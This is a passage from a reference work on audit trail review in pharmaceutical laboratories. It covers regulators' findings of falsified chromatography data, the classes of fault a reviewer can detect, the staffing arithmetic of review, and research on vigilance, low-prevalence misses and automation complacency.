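The paper review at Able was shallow because the printout could not show the missing injections. McDowall thinks reviewing on paper is still common. He writes that in many organisations, quality assurance staff have minimal expertise in reviewing electronic records and are "quite content" with signed printouts.

Electronic records can mislead a reviewer in a similar way if analysts control what goes into them. Ofni Systems' *audit trail*, a page of reposted FDA letters, includes a letter about a firm whose analysts admitted setting back the clocks on HPLC computers and repeating their analyses. FDA investigators found the clock changes in the audit trail, but the first results were already gone, and the firm had reported only the passing repeats. The agency warned that overwriting results leaves the quality unit with incomplete and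 inaccurate information. A careful check of the remaining data would therefore have confirmed a misleading record.

Another ECA Academy summary describes a laptop connected to an analytical instrument that deleted its data at every shutdown. The password was on a sticker attached to the machine. No records remained to show that the quality unit had reviewed the data, and nobody could have reviewed the data later.

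Evidence on reviewers' training is less direct, because the findings concern the people who do the tests. FDA found that Able had not routinely trained its analysts in the procedures for handling failing results. MHRA's 2016 examples include a site that treated an analyst qualified on one chromatography system as qualified on two others, without checking that the analyst understood the differences. The second person who reviews a test is usually another analyst, and a reviewer who does not know where a system stores reprocessed results is unlikely to look there.

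### Signing too late, or without independence

A review after release can still find a fault, but the product may already have reached patients. MHRA's 2016 examples include a medical gas supplier whose tanker-filling process did not ensure an independent quality check before delivery. That finding concerns batch release in general, and MHRA does not say whether anyone later reviewed an audit trail. An audit trail review signed after the tanker had left would have the same timing problem.

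At Ava, quality control had been giving the final quality assurance approval since at least 2023, although the firm's own procedure required the two to be separate. Quality control tests the product, so the department whose analysts made the trial injections also gave the last approval. Ava told FDA that this was "likely due to a temporary period of high turnover", an answer the agency found inadequate. The arrangement was still a finding in October 2025, which makes it hard to call temporary.

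### Anomalies that nobody pursued

Reviewers sometimes miss faults that are visible in the records they are checking. MHRA describes a firm that released medical oxygen although the batch records contained a failing result for oxygen content. Neither the authorised quality controller nor the Qualified Person noticed the result. The firm discovered it only while preparing its product quality review, a periodic review of past batches. It then put the mistake down to human error without checking, and did not consider telling the authorities that defective oxygen might be on the market.

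The two officials had missed the anomalous result, and the people who later found it did not follow it up. Management minutes at another site recorded all environmental monitoring results as satisfactory, despite an obvious upward trend in the clean rooms. These examples concern batch records and minutes rather than audit trails, but they show that a readable record and a formal review are not always enough.

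Able's staff did investigate one failing result, for extended-release methylphenidate tablets. They blamed the analyst's technique and declared the result invalid. FDA found no documentation to justify this, and nobody had examined the same analyst's tests on other lots, which poor technique could also have spoiled.

Ofni Systems reposts an FDA letter about a safety study in which someone had removed observations of "normal" from the data. The audit trail recorded the removals but gave no reason for them, so a reviewer who saw the entries would have had to ask the study staff for one.

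### How frequent are these findings?

Inspectors have reported failures of audit trail review for more than twenty years, but no one has published figures on how common they are. The obvious place to look is the inspection data that regulators release.

Unger's *The 10 Most-Cited MHRA GMP Inspection Deficiencies By Annex/Chapter* analyses the British agency's spreadsheet for 2018. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* summarises the rules cited most often on the US agency's Form 483s. *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) is based on 85 letters to makers of finished drugs that FDA posted between 1 January and 9 December 2025.

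| Source | Size of data set | Nearest published category | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unger | More than 6,200 rows | Annex 11, clause 9, on audit trails | 15 |
| GMP Insiders | 2,837 drug citations | 21 CFR 211.68(b), on computer controls | 87 |
| Pazhayattil and colleagues | 85 warning letters | Any data integrity concern | 15%, or about 13 |

None of these categories counts audit trail review separately. Clause 9 covers both building a trail into the system and reviewing it, so the 15 British citations could be for missing trails, unread trails or both. The 87 American citations cover a wide range of computer controls, including who can change a master record. A data integrity concern in a warning letter might be about a backdated notebook rather than an audit trail.

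FDA inspectors choose their citations from a standard list, and FDA's *Inspectional Observations and Citations* explains that one regulation can have several. RegDataLab, which displays inspection data, lists a citation called "Second person sign off" under 21 CFR 211.194(a)(8), the rule on second-person review. Counting these citations would not help much in measuring skipped audit trail review, since an inspector could presumably cite a missing signature even when someone had read the record's audit trail.

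FDA has also cited firms for unread audit trails under several rules. In Ava's letter, it cited the missing review procedure under the rule on laboratory controls, as part of a broader charge about the quality unit. It used the rule on computer controls to cite the firm that left the audit trail out of its data review. At Able, it included the unread trails in an observation about the quality unit's authority to investigate errors. Counting these citations therefore requires reading the full text of the observations.

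The published data on inspection findings are incomplete. FDA's *Inspection Observations* states that the agency's spreadsheets leave out Form 483s that inspectors prepared by hand. MHRA's web page for the British series, *Good manufacturing practice inspection deficiencies* (2014), lists no update after October 2020, when the agency added the 2019 data. In *FOI 23/235* (2023), a reply to a freedom of information request, MHRA withheld the figures for 2020 to 2022 because it expected to publish them shortly.

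By the available numbers, data integrity is a serious part of inspectors' work, though not the largest. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice inspection deficiencies 2013* attributes that year's rise in critical deficiencies per inspection to data integrity findings. McDowall reports that a quarter of FDA's data integrity citations from 2005 to 2017 involved peak integration, the step in which the analyst in the invented tablet batch example moved the baseline. But in the 2025 letters, Pazhayattil and colleagues found that the most frequent complaint was about identity testing of ingredients, which appeared in 49 of the 85 letters.

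The same analysis found data integrity concerns in 60 per cent of warning letters to Indian sites, 21 per cent of those to Chinese sites and 10 per cent of those to American sites. It covered only sites that had received warning letters, so these figures do not show how common such problems are among all laboratories in each country.

### The missing denominator

Calculating a rate from these findings would require knowing how many laboratories review their trails properly. FDA carried out 989 drug quality inspections in fiscal 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*, but it did not choose the sites at random. Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* describes the agency using past inspection results, adverse event reports and other data to identify high-risk facilities. Some inspections, like the one that exposed Able, follow a tip.

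An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a share p of laboratories skips audit trail review, inspectors visit those laboratories s times as often as the others, and they notice the lapse in a share d of their visits. The share of inspections that report it is:

p × s × d / (p × s + 1 − p)

Inspection data alone cannot show how many laboratories skip the review. If 10 per cent skip it, and inspectors visit those laboratories three times as often as others and notice half the lapses, 12.5 per cent of inspections will report a lapse. The figure is the same if 25 per cent skip it and inspectors choose sites at random, again noticing half the lapses.

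Good reviews are even harder to count because a Form 483 lists objectionable conditions. If a colleague spots an improper baseline and has it corrected before release, the correction doesn't appear on the form. McDowall concludes that regulated laboratories have learned "very little" since Able, but also that many companies, particularly larger ones, have closed their compliance gaps.

### What caused the failures

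Neither Able's Form 483 nor Ava's warning letter cites the number of entries as an obstacle. McDowall blames Able's senior managers, who made it clear that staff would lose their jobs if batches failed. Analysts falsified results under that pressure, supervisors joined in, and the head of quality directed some of the falsification. Even with more time or better search tools, reviewers would still have reported to these same people.

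Ava looks more like neglect, with poor tools and perhaps too few staff. Nobody had written a procedure for reviewing the trails, analysts could delete files, and an instrument kept crashing. The firm's remark about turnover is the closest thing in either case to a claim of overwork. But that remark was about who gave final approval, and it would not explain a written instruction to leave trial injections out of the raw data.

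Tools were the obstacle at Guangxi Yulin and with the laptop that erased its data, because reviewers could not have recovered changes that the instruments had not kept. The firm with the deleted sterile-product tests did have the information, and despite the volume, its staff found 25 deletions once they looked. The volume may have discouraged them from looking earlier.

The oxygen case is the hardest to classify. Two officials missed a failing result on a record they were responsible for checking, and nobody established whether they were rushed, tired or not reading it. The firm attributed the miss to human error, which would cover all three.

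McDowall lists newer forms of manipulation: short or aborted runs made to preview a result, invented instrument faults, and slight changes to the integration of system suitability injections to invalidate the whole run. Each could pass for an ordinary laboratory event, so a reviewer might need to compare many runs to see a pattern.

Inspection reports are a poor guide to how often honest reviewers miss an improper change among thousands of proper entries. Inspectors can easily document a missing procedure or a disabled audit trail, but they can report a missed change only if they happen to find it themselves.

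## Which faults a reviewer can see in an audit trail

Some of the faults that inspectors found would have been obvious to anyone who opened the audit trail, but others could have escaped a colleague who read every line. The table below sorts faults into four classes by how much a reviewer has to look at to see them. The classes are this reference's own, not a regulator's.

| Class | What exposes the fault | Example |
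|---|---|---|
| Single-entry fault | One entry | An analyst reintegrates a peak and gives no reason |
| Mismatch | Two records that should agree | A trial injection is in another folder and missing from the report |
| Pattern | Many records taken together | One analyst's changes cluster in the evening |
| Unrecorded fault | Nothing in the audit trail | Someone deletes a file outside the application, or never records a result |

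How easily a reviewer can find a fault depends on the laboratory's software as well as on what the analyst did. A deleted result can be among the easiest faults to find if the software records the deletion, or among the hardest if it doesn't.

### Faults that show in one entry

Suppose the analyst in the tablet example, asmith, had left the reason blank when moving the baseline at 11:31:05. The reviewer would see that asmith lowered the baseline from 1.2 to 0.8 units without explaining why. FDA wants firms to document a justification for reprocessing, so the blank would be a fault whether or not the new baseline was right. The reviewer could send the record back without opening the chromatogram.

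A reviewer can miss even this fault. Technology Networks describes "silent" audit trails, which do not ask the user for a reason and typically cover system-level events or method development. If a laboratory had left its routine testing in silent mode, every reintegration would have a blank reason, and this one would not stand out. The reviewer would have to know how the software was configured to notice the problem.

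A single entry can also show a deletion inside the application. In an FDA letter that Ofni Systems reposts, a laboratory's procedure called for six injections of the standard to check the instrument's precision. On 5 January 2016 the laboratory made seven, and the audit trail showed that someone had permanently deleted the seventh. The analyst told the investigator that extra injections were laboratory practice.

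Deleting one injection can turn a failed precision check into a pass. In an invented example, six injections give peak areas of 1,000, 1,002, 998, 1,001, 999 and 1,000, and a seventh gives 1,060. The usual measure of precision is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It is 0.14 per cent for the first six injections and 2.25 per cent for all seven. If the limit is 2 per cent, the check fails unless the seventh injection is deleted.

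### The comparison with crossed-out entries

FDA compares audit trail review to assessing cross-outs on paper, and the comparison fits the correction at 09:05:40, where asmith changed a sample weight from 251.0 to 215.0 mg. The audit trail shows everything a correction on paper would, plus the time. The reviewer's job is also the same as for critical data corrected on paper, where PIC/S wants the reviewer to verify that there is a valid reason for the change and that supporting evidence is available.

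The comparison is weaker in how the reviewer finds the change. A cross-out is next to the value it changes, so anyone who reads the value sees it. The electronic report shows 95.4 per cent with no mark, and the reviewer may have to open a separate list to learn that there was an earlier figure. The European rules partly reflect this difference. According to Technology Networks, the GMP chapter on documentation calls for a reason only "where appropriate", because on paper the reason may be obvious. Annex 11 calls for a reason for every change or deletion of GMP-relevant data.

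A cross-out also shows directly which number changed. In the audit trail, the entry at 11:31:05 records only a change to a setting. Its effect appears in another entry four seconds later, where the result moves from 94.2 to 95.4 per cent. A reviewer who reads "1.2 units" and "0.8 units" has to connect the two entries and remember that the limit is 95.

Finally, cross-outs are rare enough to stand out, whereas an improper change may be one of thousands of routine entries that tire the reader. FDA's comparison is still useful for deciding who should review the audit trail and when, because it places the trail with the rest of the record, but it is a poor guide to how difficult the review is. It also covers only changes to a recorded value, so it does not help with a second set of results in another folder.

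### Testing a plausible reason

A reviewer can easily question a blank reason, but most analysts who wanted to hide something would presumably fill it in, and "Baseline set wrongly" is quick to type. Software can make this even easier by offering preset reasons. Technology Networks recommends presets suited to the context, with free text where the user needs to add more, because they save typing and keep the wording consistent. But consistent wording also makes a false reason look the same as a true one.

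The reviewer therefore needs other evidence to test the reason. The invented tablet run contains three reasons that a reviewer could check:

| Reason given | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Typing error", weight changed from 251.0 to 215.0 mg | A balance printout showing 215.0 mg | A printout showing 251.0 mg |
| "Air bubble in pump", injection 5 aborted | Unstable pump pressure just before 10:16 | Steady pressure until the analyst stopped the run |
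| "Baseline set wrongly", line moved from 1.2 to 0.8 units | A flat signal near 0.8 units on both sides of the peak | A flat signal near 1.2 units on both sides |

The weight correction could have the largest effect of the three, although it looks the most innocent. As in the Able case, a lower weight gives a higher result, so changing 251.0 to 215.0 multiplies the result by 251/215, an increase of about 17 per cent. The baseline change raised the result by little more than 1 per cent.

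To make these checks, the reviewer needs the raw data, meaning the stored signal rather than a picture of the final peak. The reviewer's account must be able to open the signal, the earlier result and the pump's event log. Technology Networks advises using a large screen, with the audit trail in one window and the data in another. Where quality assurance staff do not know the software, it suggests that an experienced laboratory user operate it under their direction. This helps, but the staff may not know which folders the user has left unopened.

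The reviewer also needs to know the method well enough to recognise a wrong baseline. FDA's *KVK-Tech, Inc MARCS-CMS 592387* (2020), a warning letter to a Pennsylvania drug maker, describes what can happen when the reviewer misses an error of this kind. The firm tested phentermine capsules for impurities whose peaks overlapped, so the analyst had to decide how to divide the area between them. KVK-Tech recognised in 2016 that its analysts were doing this badly and trained them that May. In December an analyst again integrated the peaks wrongly, and the second reviewer missed the error. Proper integration would have put the batch over the impurity limit. The batch stayed on the market until it failed another test in June 2017.

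FDA also found that the firm's written procedure contained an example with incorrect integration settings that would understate impurities. An analyst could have followed it honestly and given a truthful reason, and a reviewer who checked the work against the procedure could reasonably have approved it. The letter does not establish whether anyone meant to hide the failing result. Either way, a reviewer could see the fault only by judging the peaks independently of the analyst and the procedure.

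### Records that should agree

In a mismatch, each record can look sound when read alone. In a different version of the tablet test, asmith injects the tablet solution at 08:40, before creating the official sequence, and saves the run in a folder called "Test". The result is 94.1 per cent. The analyst then prepares a new solution from other tablets, runs the official sequence and gets 95.3 per cent, which goes in the report. Nobody has changed a number, so a reviewer who reads every entry for the official sequence will find nothing to question.

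The reviewer needs a count from outside the folder. If the instrument's log shows nine injections that morning and the official sequence lists eight, one is unaccounted for. It might be pure solvent injected to flush the column, so the reviewer still has to find the file and check which solution was in the vial.

A reviewer can also check injections against the laboratory notebook. FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026) describes trial injections of product samples and notes that the notebook had no details of how the analyst prepared them. A reviewer who matched injections to preparations would have found samples with no recorded preparation.

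PIC/S expects this kind of search for unreported data, and wants the review procedure to include associated logbooks and paper records. But a comparison works only while both records exist. Ofni Systems reposts an FDA letter about a server with a "Test" folder, where analysts could save injections and then delete them. The folder had no audit trail and the backup files were overwritten, so what began as a mismatch became a largely unrecorded fault. The firm could not establish what the analysts had injected, who had done it or when they had deleted the files.

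Other mismatches involve records that a laboratory reviewer might not think to open. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports on a January 2025 FDA warning letter to Global Calcium, an Indian maker of drug ingredients. FDA objected that the firm's batch records and equipment logbooks showed the same equipment making two different ingredients at the same time. A reviewer who read only one of the batch records might have passed it.

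A year later, inspectors compared the firm's water sampling registers with the records of the fingerprint system on the sampling room door. The Form 483 for that visit (FDA, 2026) lists samples that employees had signed for on dates when the door system had no record of them entering. One register entry gave the time of sampling as 11:06 on 9 January, but the door system recorded a different employee entering at that time. The employees told the inspectors that they always used the door panel and always sampled alone.

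These are inspectors' observations, not a final finding by the agency. When the inspection ended, the firm was still investigating but had found no equipment malfunction or communication error. A faulty door system would make true registers look false, so a mismatch needs to be investigated before anyone draws a conclusion. But a reviewer who read only the register would have had no reason to investigate.

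Comparing every record with every other is seldom practical. Six records of one test, such as a notebook, a balance printout, an instrument log, a sequence, a door log and a report, make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The records in most pairs have little to do with each other, so the reviewer has to know which records should agree. Global Calcium's own checks did not help with that. According to the Form 483, the firm's data integrity checklist confirmed that procedures were in place but did not compare equipment logbooks with batch records.

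### Patterns across many records

Sometimes every entry is defensible and no two records conflict, but the entries look odd as a group. Suppose an analyst reintegrated 20 peaks in three months, each time giving "Baseline set wrongly" as the reason. Seven of the changes came after 18:00, although only a tenth of the laboratory's work is done then. Five colleagues shared the reviews, so each saw one or two of the evening changes and none had reason to find them unusual.

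If the analyst's changes followed the laboratory's normal hours, about two of the 20 would fall in the evening. The probability of seven or more is:

P(X ≥ 7) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 20, or about 0.002

The strength of this evidence depends on when the analyst normally works and how many analysts are under review. If the analyst works a late shift and does a third of all tests after 18:00, the expected number is 6.7 and seven is ordinary. In a laboratory with 30 analysts who each do few tests after 18:00, the chance that at least one shows a cluster this large by luck is about 7 per cent. A reviewer can use the pattern to choose whose chromatograms to open, but must read them to judge whether the changes were proper.

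Results can cluster too, as well as timing and user. PIC/S says that a firm buying tests from a contractor can look across a larger data set for results that repeat or vary less than they should. Real measurements scatter, so a long run of nearly identical values may mean that someone copied them. PIC/S also suggests watching for raw materials that often only just meet their specification, because these give a supplier an incentive to falsify results.

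A lack of bad results can also be a warning. Global Calcium tested its water for endotoxins, bacterial fragments that can cause fever, using a reagent that forms a gel when they are present. FDA noted that the firm had reported no discrepant, atypical or invalid result since August 2023. Inspectors then watched an analyst record negative results for tubes in which a semi-solid gel had formed, and each of those results would have looked normal on paper by itself.

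Sachin Bhandari, a consultant at TrustBridge Compliance, described a similar problem in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. A European drug company had built an AI tool to rate the risk posed by deviations, which are departures from the approved production process. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and content for the corrective action. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable on its own.

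During a periodic review, reviewers compared the model's deviation ratings across sites. At one site, the model had rated every deviation medium or low, though some should have been high. The developers had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and gave a low or at most medium rating when they were absent. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

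Bhandari was reporting on his own client, which he does not name, and he advises companies on this kind of problem. His account is best read as a credible illustration. He does not say how many ratings or errors there were, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it.

It also leaves open whether the approvers could have done better while still reviewing one rating at a time. If some deviations were plainly high-risk, a person who rated them from the incident description before seeing the tool's proposal might have disagreed with it. The tool's ratings of those deviations would then have been single-entry faults that the approvers missed. But disagreement over a few ratings would not have revealed the cause. To find it, someone had to notice that no deviation at one site was ever rated high.

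### Events that left no entry

Some chromatography software stores each run as a file in an ordinary computer folder and keeps the audit trail entries inside that file. Technology Networks explains that if a user deletes the file through the operating system instead of the application, the audit trail does not record the deletion, and the entries about the run disappear with it.

If asmith did this with the 08:40 trial injection, the reviewer would see a list that began at 09:02:11. Its entries would be accurate, but rereading them or having a second person read them would not reveal the missing run. The reviewer could learn of it only from something the analyst had not removed, such as the instrument's injection count, a backup copy or the computer's recycle bin, where inspectors found the deleted sequences at Ava.

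Paper records can be partly protected against such gaps. FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, and numbered blank forms that the firm accounts for after use, so that a missing page or form is noticeable. Software can number its runs for the same purpose, but this works only if the software handles every run and nobody can reset the count.

Paper records can also disappear before a reviewer sees them. In a March 2026 letter to Tentamus India, FDA (2026) describes two garbage bags of torn records that included chromatographic results. For one study, the official file held only handwritten values, while the original data were in the bags. A reviewer of that file would have seen figures with no cross-outs. Staff had also written results and method changes in personal diaries.

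Faults are hardest to see in an audit trail when no one recorded the correct result. Global Calcium's microbiologist counted bacterial colonies on plates from water samples. FDA's inspectors looked at the same plates and saw that he had not counted all the colonies and had combined separate ones. He told them that he counted touching colonies as one. Several plates had so many colonies that he should have reported them as too numerous to count.

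If the first analyst had typed his count into a computer, the audit trail would have shown one new value, entered once and never changed. The firm had a second analyst verify the results, but that person checked only the documents and did not recount the plates. To find the error, the second analyst would have needed the plate or a photograph of it. PIC/S suggests photographs as one way to preserve such evidence. In an August 2026 letter to another Indian firm, Auriga Research, FDA (2026) says more generally that a lack of reliable data compromises the quality unit's ability to do its job.

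### What reading every entry can cover

A reviewer who reads entry by entry can find faults contained in a single entry, in principle at any volume, because each fault is visible on its own line. If the analyst has given a plausible reason, the reviewer must also open the data behind the entry. Whether reviewers keep noticing such faults as the number of entries grows is a separate question.

To find a mismatch, a reviewer has to compare the trail with a second record, and someone has to have decided in advance which records should agree. Careful reading of the trail alone may turn up a hint, such as an injection number that skips from 14 to 16, but a trial run in a separate folder may not leave one.

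A reviewer who reads 200 changes is less likely to remember which ones were made in the evening than one who reads 20. But counting the evening changes, or having software search for them, gives better evidence when there are more changes to check. If a tenth of changes are normally made in the evening, 7 out of 20 could be luck in a large laboratory, but 70 out of 200 could hardly be. Reading every entry therefore reveals patterns only when one person sees enough of the entries and keeps a tally.

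A reviewer cannot find unrecorded faults in an audit trail, however few entries it has and however carefully they read them. The remedy has to come from other records, physical evidence or software that prevents deletion.

This also limits what a laboratory can learn by planting improper changes in copies of its records to test its reviewers. A reviewer who catches all 300 planted changes has shown only that they can catch single-entry faults. To test whether reviewers catch mismatches, the laboratory would have to hide an unreported injection in another folder and see whether anyone looked for it.

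## How detection falls as records multiply

To catch a fault, even one visible in a single entry, a reviewer has to read the entry and notice what is wrong. Both become harder as records multiply. A laboratory may not have enough staff hours to read every entry, and reviewers are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. Hiring more reviewers helps a laboratory read more entries but does little to help each reviewer notice rare faults.

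### The hours needed to read everything

If a laboratory's systems made 100,000 entries a month and each took two minutes to read, reading them all would take about 3,333 hours. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the laboratory would need about 21 people to do this full-time.

The result depends heavily on the figure of two minutes per entry. A reviewer can pass "Created sequence" in a few seconds, but may need ten minutes to check "Baseline set wrongly" against the chromatogram.

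| Average time per entry | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 139 | 0.9 |
| 30 seconds | 833 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 3,333 | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 104 |

A laboratory with only one reviewer is close to the first row, regardless of its written procedure. If the reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 1,000 most important changes, that takes 83 of the 160 hours. The remaining time allows less than three seconds for each of the other 99,000 entries, which is long enough to read a line but not to check it against anything.

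Deadlines make the shortage worse, because reviewers must check critical entries before a batch is released. If half the month's entries concerned batches due for release in the same week, reading them at two minutes each would take 42 people that week.

There seems to be no published count of how many entries a laboratory system makes per batch, day or month, so 100,000 is a round number for the arithmetic, not an estimate of a typical count. LCGC North America, a chromatography magazine, mentions "thousands" of entries in a networked chromatography system, without giving a period. *A Novel, Enhanced, and Sustainable Approach to Audit Trail Review* (Russo, 2025) describes how the drug company Eli Lilly reduced its review burden, but gives no entry counts or hours.

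The nearest count comes from the University of Michigan Health System, which collected over 4 million access-log records in one week, according to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011). Such records mostly show who looked at a patient's file, and a reader would need much less than two minutes for each. But even at one second each, reading them all would take 28 people a 40-hour week. Auditors who visited a Latin American HIV research network to check clinical data ran out of time with far fewer records. They left 76 per cent of the 39,269 selected entries unaudited, according to *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality*.

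*Audit Trail Review* (2021), an industry paper on clinical trials by eClinical Forum and SCDM, points out that the audit trail grows in proportion to the volume of data. Reviewers run short when entries grow faster than staff, because a laboratory that doubles both its tests and its staff has as many hours per entry as before. If 40 analysts make the 100,000 entries, each produces 2,500 a month, which take 83 hours to read. The laboratory needs about one full-time reviewer for every two analysts. If new instruments double the number of entries per analyst, it needs about one reviewer for each analyst.

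### Watching for a long time

Even with all 21 reviewers, the laboratory would still need to know how much they noticed. Research on this question began with radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, reports that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar.

*Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test Norman Mackworth devised in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in short, equal steps for two hours and responded whenever it made a double-length step. Their performance declined after 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

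Detection can fall for two reasons, and *Beyond detection rate* argues that researchers should measure them separately. The watcher may become worse at telling a double step from a single one, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or the watcher may tell them apart as well as before but require more evidence before responding, which is a change in response bias. Similarly, a tired reviewer might fail to see that a baseline had moved, or might see it and let it pass.

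### Looking for something rare

Mackworth's double steps were rare, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when they cut the prevalence, or the share of images that contained a target, from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in other searches, including those for road hazards, letters and skin lesions.

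Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. The service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for a miss rate of up to 30 per cent among radiologists.

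This is probably the most relevant experiment for laboratories, because the readers were professionals doing their usual job and the cancers were the same in both conditions, so differences in case difficulty cannot explain the result. But the radiologists may have been more careful in a session they knew was a test, which could account for some of the gap.

### Why "nothing wrong" becomes the easy answer

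Most of the research attributes the effect to response bias. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, reports that earlier work consistently found that as targets become rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, while their ability to tell targets from other items changes little.

Signal detection theory shows why this happens. Suppose each entry gives the reader an impression of wrongness, x. For proper entries, x varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For improper ones it varies equally widely around a higher value, d′, which measures the reader's sensitivity. The reader queries an entry when x is above a threshold k. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then:

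Share of improper entries missed = Φ(k − d′)

False alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

The false alarm rate is the share of proper entries that the reader wrongly queries. If a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad, and p is the prevalence, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is:

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The second term is zero when half the entries are improper, and it grows as improper entries become rarer. The table shows the result for a reader with d′ = 3, who would miss about 7 per cent of targets at 50 per cent prevalence, roughly the rate Wolfe and his colleagues found.

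| Prevalence | Best threshold k | Improper entries missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 79% | 0.007% |

The reader is equally good at telling proper from improper entries in every row. If 100 of 10,000 entries are improper, a reader who kept the threshold at 1.50 would miss about 7 of them and wrongly query about 660 proper entries. A reader who raised it to 3.03 would miss 51 and wrongly query 12. The second reader would look more accurate, with 63 mistakes instead of nearly 670, but would miss about half of the improper entries.

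In a laboratory, missing a change is worse than raising a needless query, since a missed change can put a failing batch on sale and a needless query takes a few minutes. If a miss counts as 99 times worse, the best threshold at 1 per cent prevalence falls back to 1.50. But a needless query immediately brings the reviewer extra work and perhaps an irritated colleague, while the reviewer may never hear about a miss. Reviewers may well set their thresholds by the consequences they notice.

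### How a run of clean reviews leads to skimming

Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, which determines how long a person searches before giving up. Rare targets seem to lower it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* says that people then inspect less of an image before answering that nothing is there. It cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had never looked directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed.

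Laboratory reviewers can learn the same habit from experience. Suppose one record in 200 contains an improper change. A reviewer who signs without opening anything will, on average, sign 199 clean records before the first bad one. If the reviewer opens eight chromatograms at first, then five, then two, the outcome is nearly always the same, so checking less seems harmless. Even after signing a bad record, the reviewer will have no reason to change unless someone else finds the fault.

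Expectations also affect how people judge the items they do look at. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains that people who have learned from experience that targets are rare start out closer to deciding that an item is harmless. A reviewer who expects "Baseline set wrongly" to be true needs stronger evidence against it than one with no expectation.

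Boredom may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the group with rare targets reported more wandering overall. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding target prevalence often improved them little.

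Dewis and colleagues did not conclude that mind wandering is the whole explanation, because the best models were usually only slightly better than the others, and two decades of other work point to a direct effect of rarity. The participants also reported their own mind wandering, and the experiment did not control it, so it is uncertain how much of the link is causal. Still, LCGC North America describes reviewing chromatograms one by one for signs of manual integration as "only marginally more interesting than watching paint dry", and anyone who has done that job will find the result familiar.

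Mind-wandering and skimming affect a reviewer's speed differently. In this experiment, people took longer to answer correctly that there was no target when their minds had wandered, and less time when targets were rare. A laboratory that logs review times might therefore catch a reviewer who signs in ten seconds, but it could not conclude that one who took ten minutes was paying attention.

### Attempts to counter the effect

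The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Slowing people's responses did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only change that worked was inserting short bursts of common targets, with feedback, between longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. People then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

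Later attempts have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are planted test cases, did not improve sensitivity over having two readers screen the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which also studied planted cases, calls the effect "particularly stubborn". False feedback can work. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people detected more rare targets after researchers told them that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. A quality unit would find it hard to justify misleading its reviewers this way, because it asks them to sign truthful records.

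A laboratory could try an honest version of the bursts by giving reviewers a short set of records with many planted changes, telling them what they missed, and then returning them to routine work. Reviewers would probably raise more needless queries, which take time the laboratory may not have.

Planted changes also give misleading results if the laboratory puts them all in one session. A reviewer who finds all 300 planted changes in a set of 600 entries has shown how well they read when half the entries are improper. To measure routine performance, the laboratory would have to spread the changes out, as Evans and colleagues did with their mammograms. At one planted change per 1,000 entries, a test with 300 changes would require reviewers to read 300,000 entries, which is three months' output for the illustrative laboratory.

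### Trusting the software

Software often guides reviewers. A chromatography system may, for example, mark a run green if nobody has changed its data. This saves time, but it also leaves the reviewer monitoring an automated system, and people tend to become complacent in that role. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed much of the research on this complacency in 2010.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should and so missing failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it cites, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors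 when they have several tasks at once and are at the end of a shift. A colleague who reviews records between their own analyses, late on the day before batch release, would meet these conditions.

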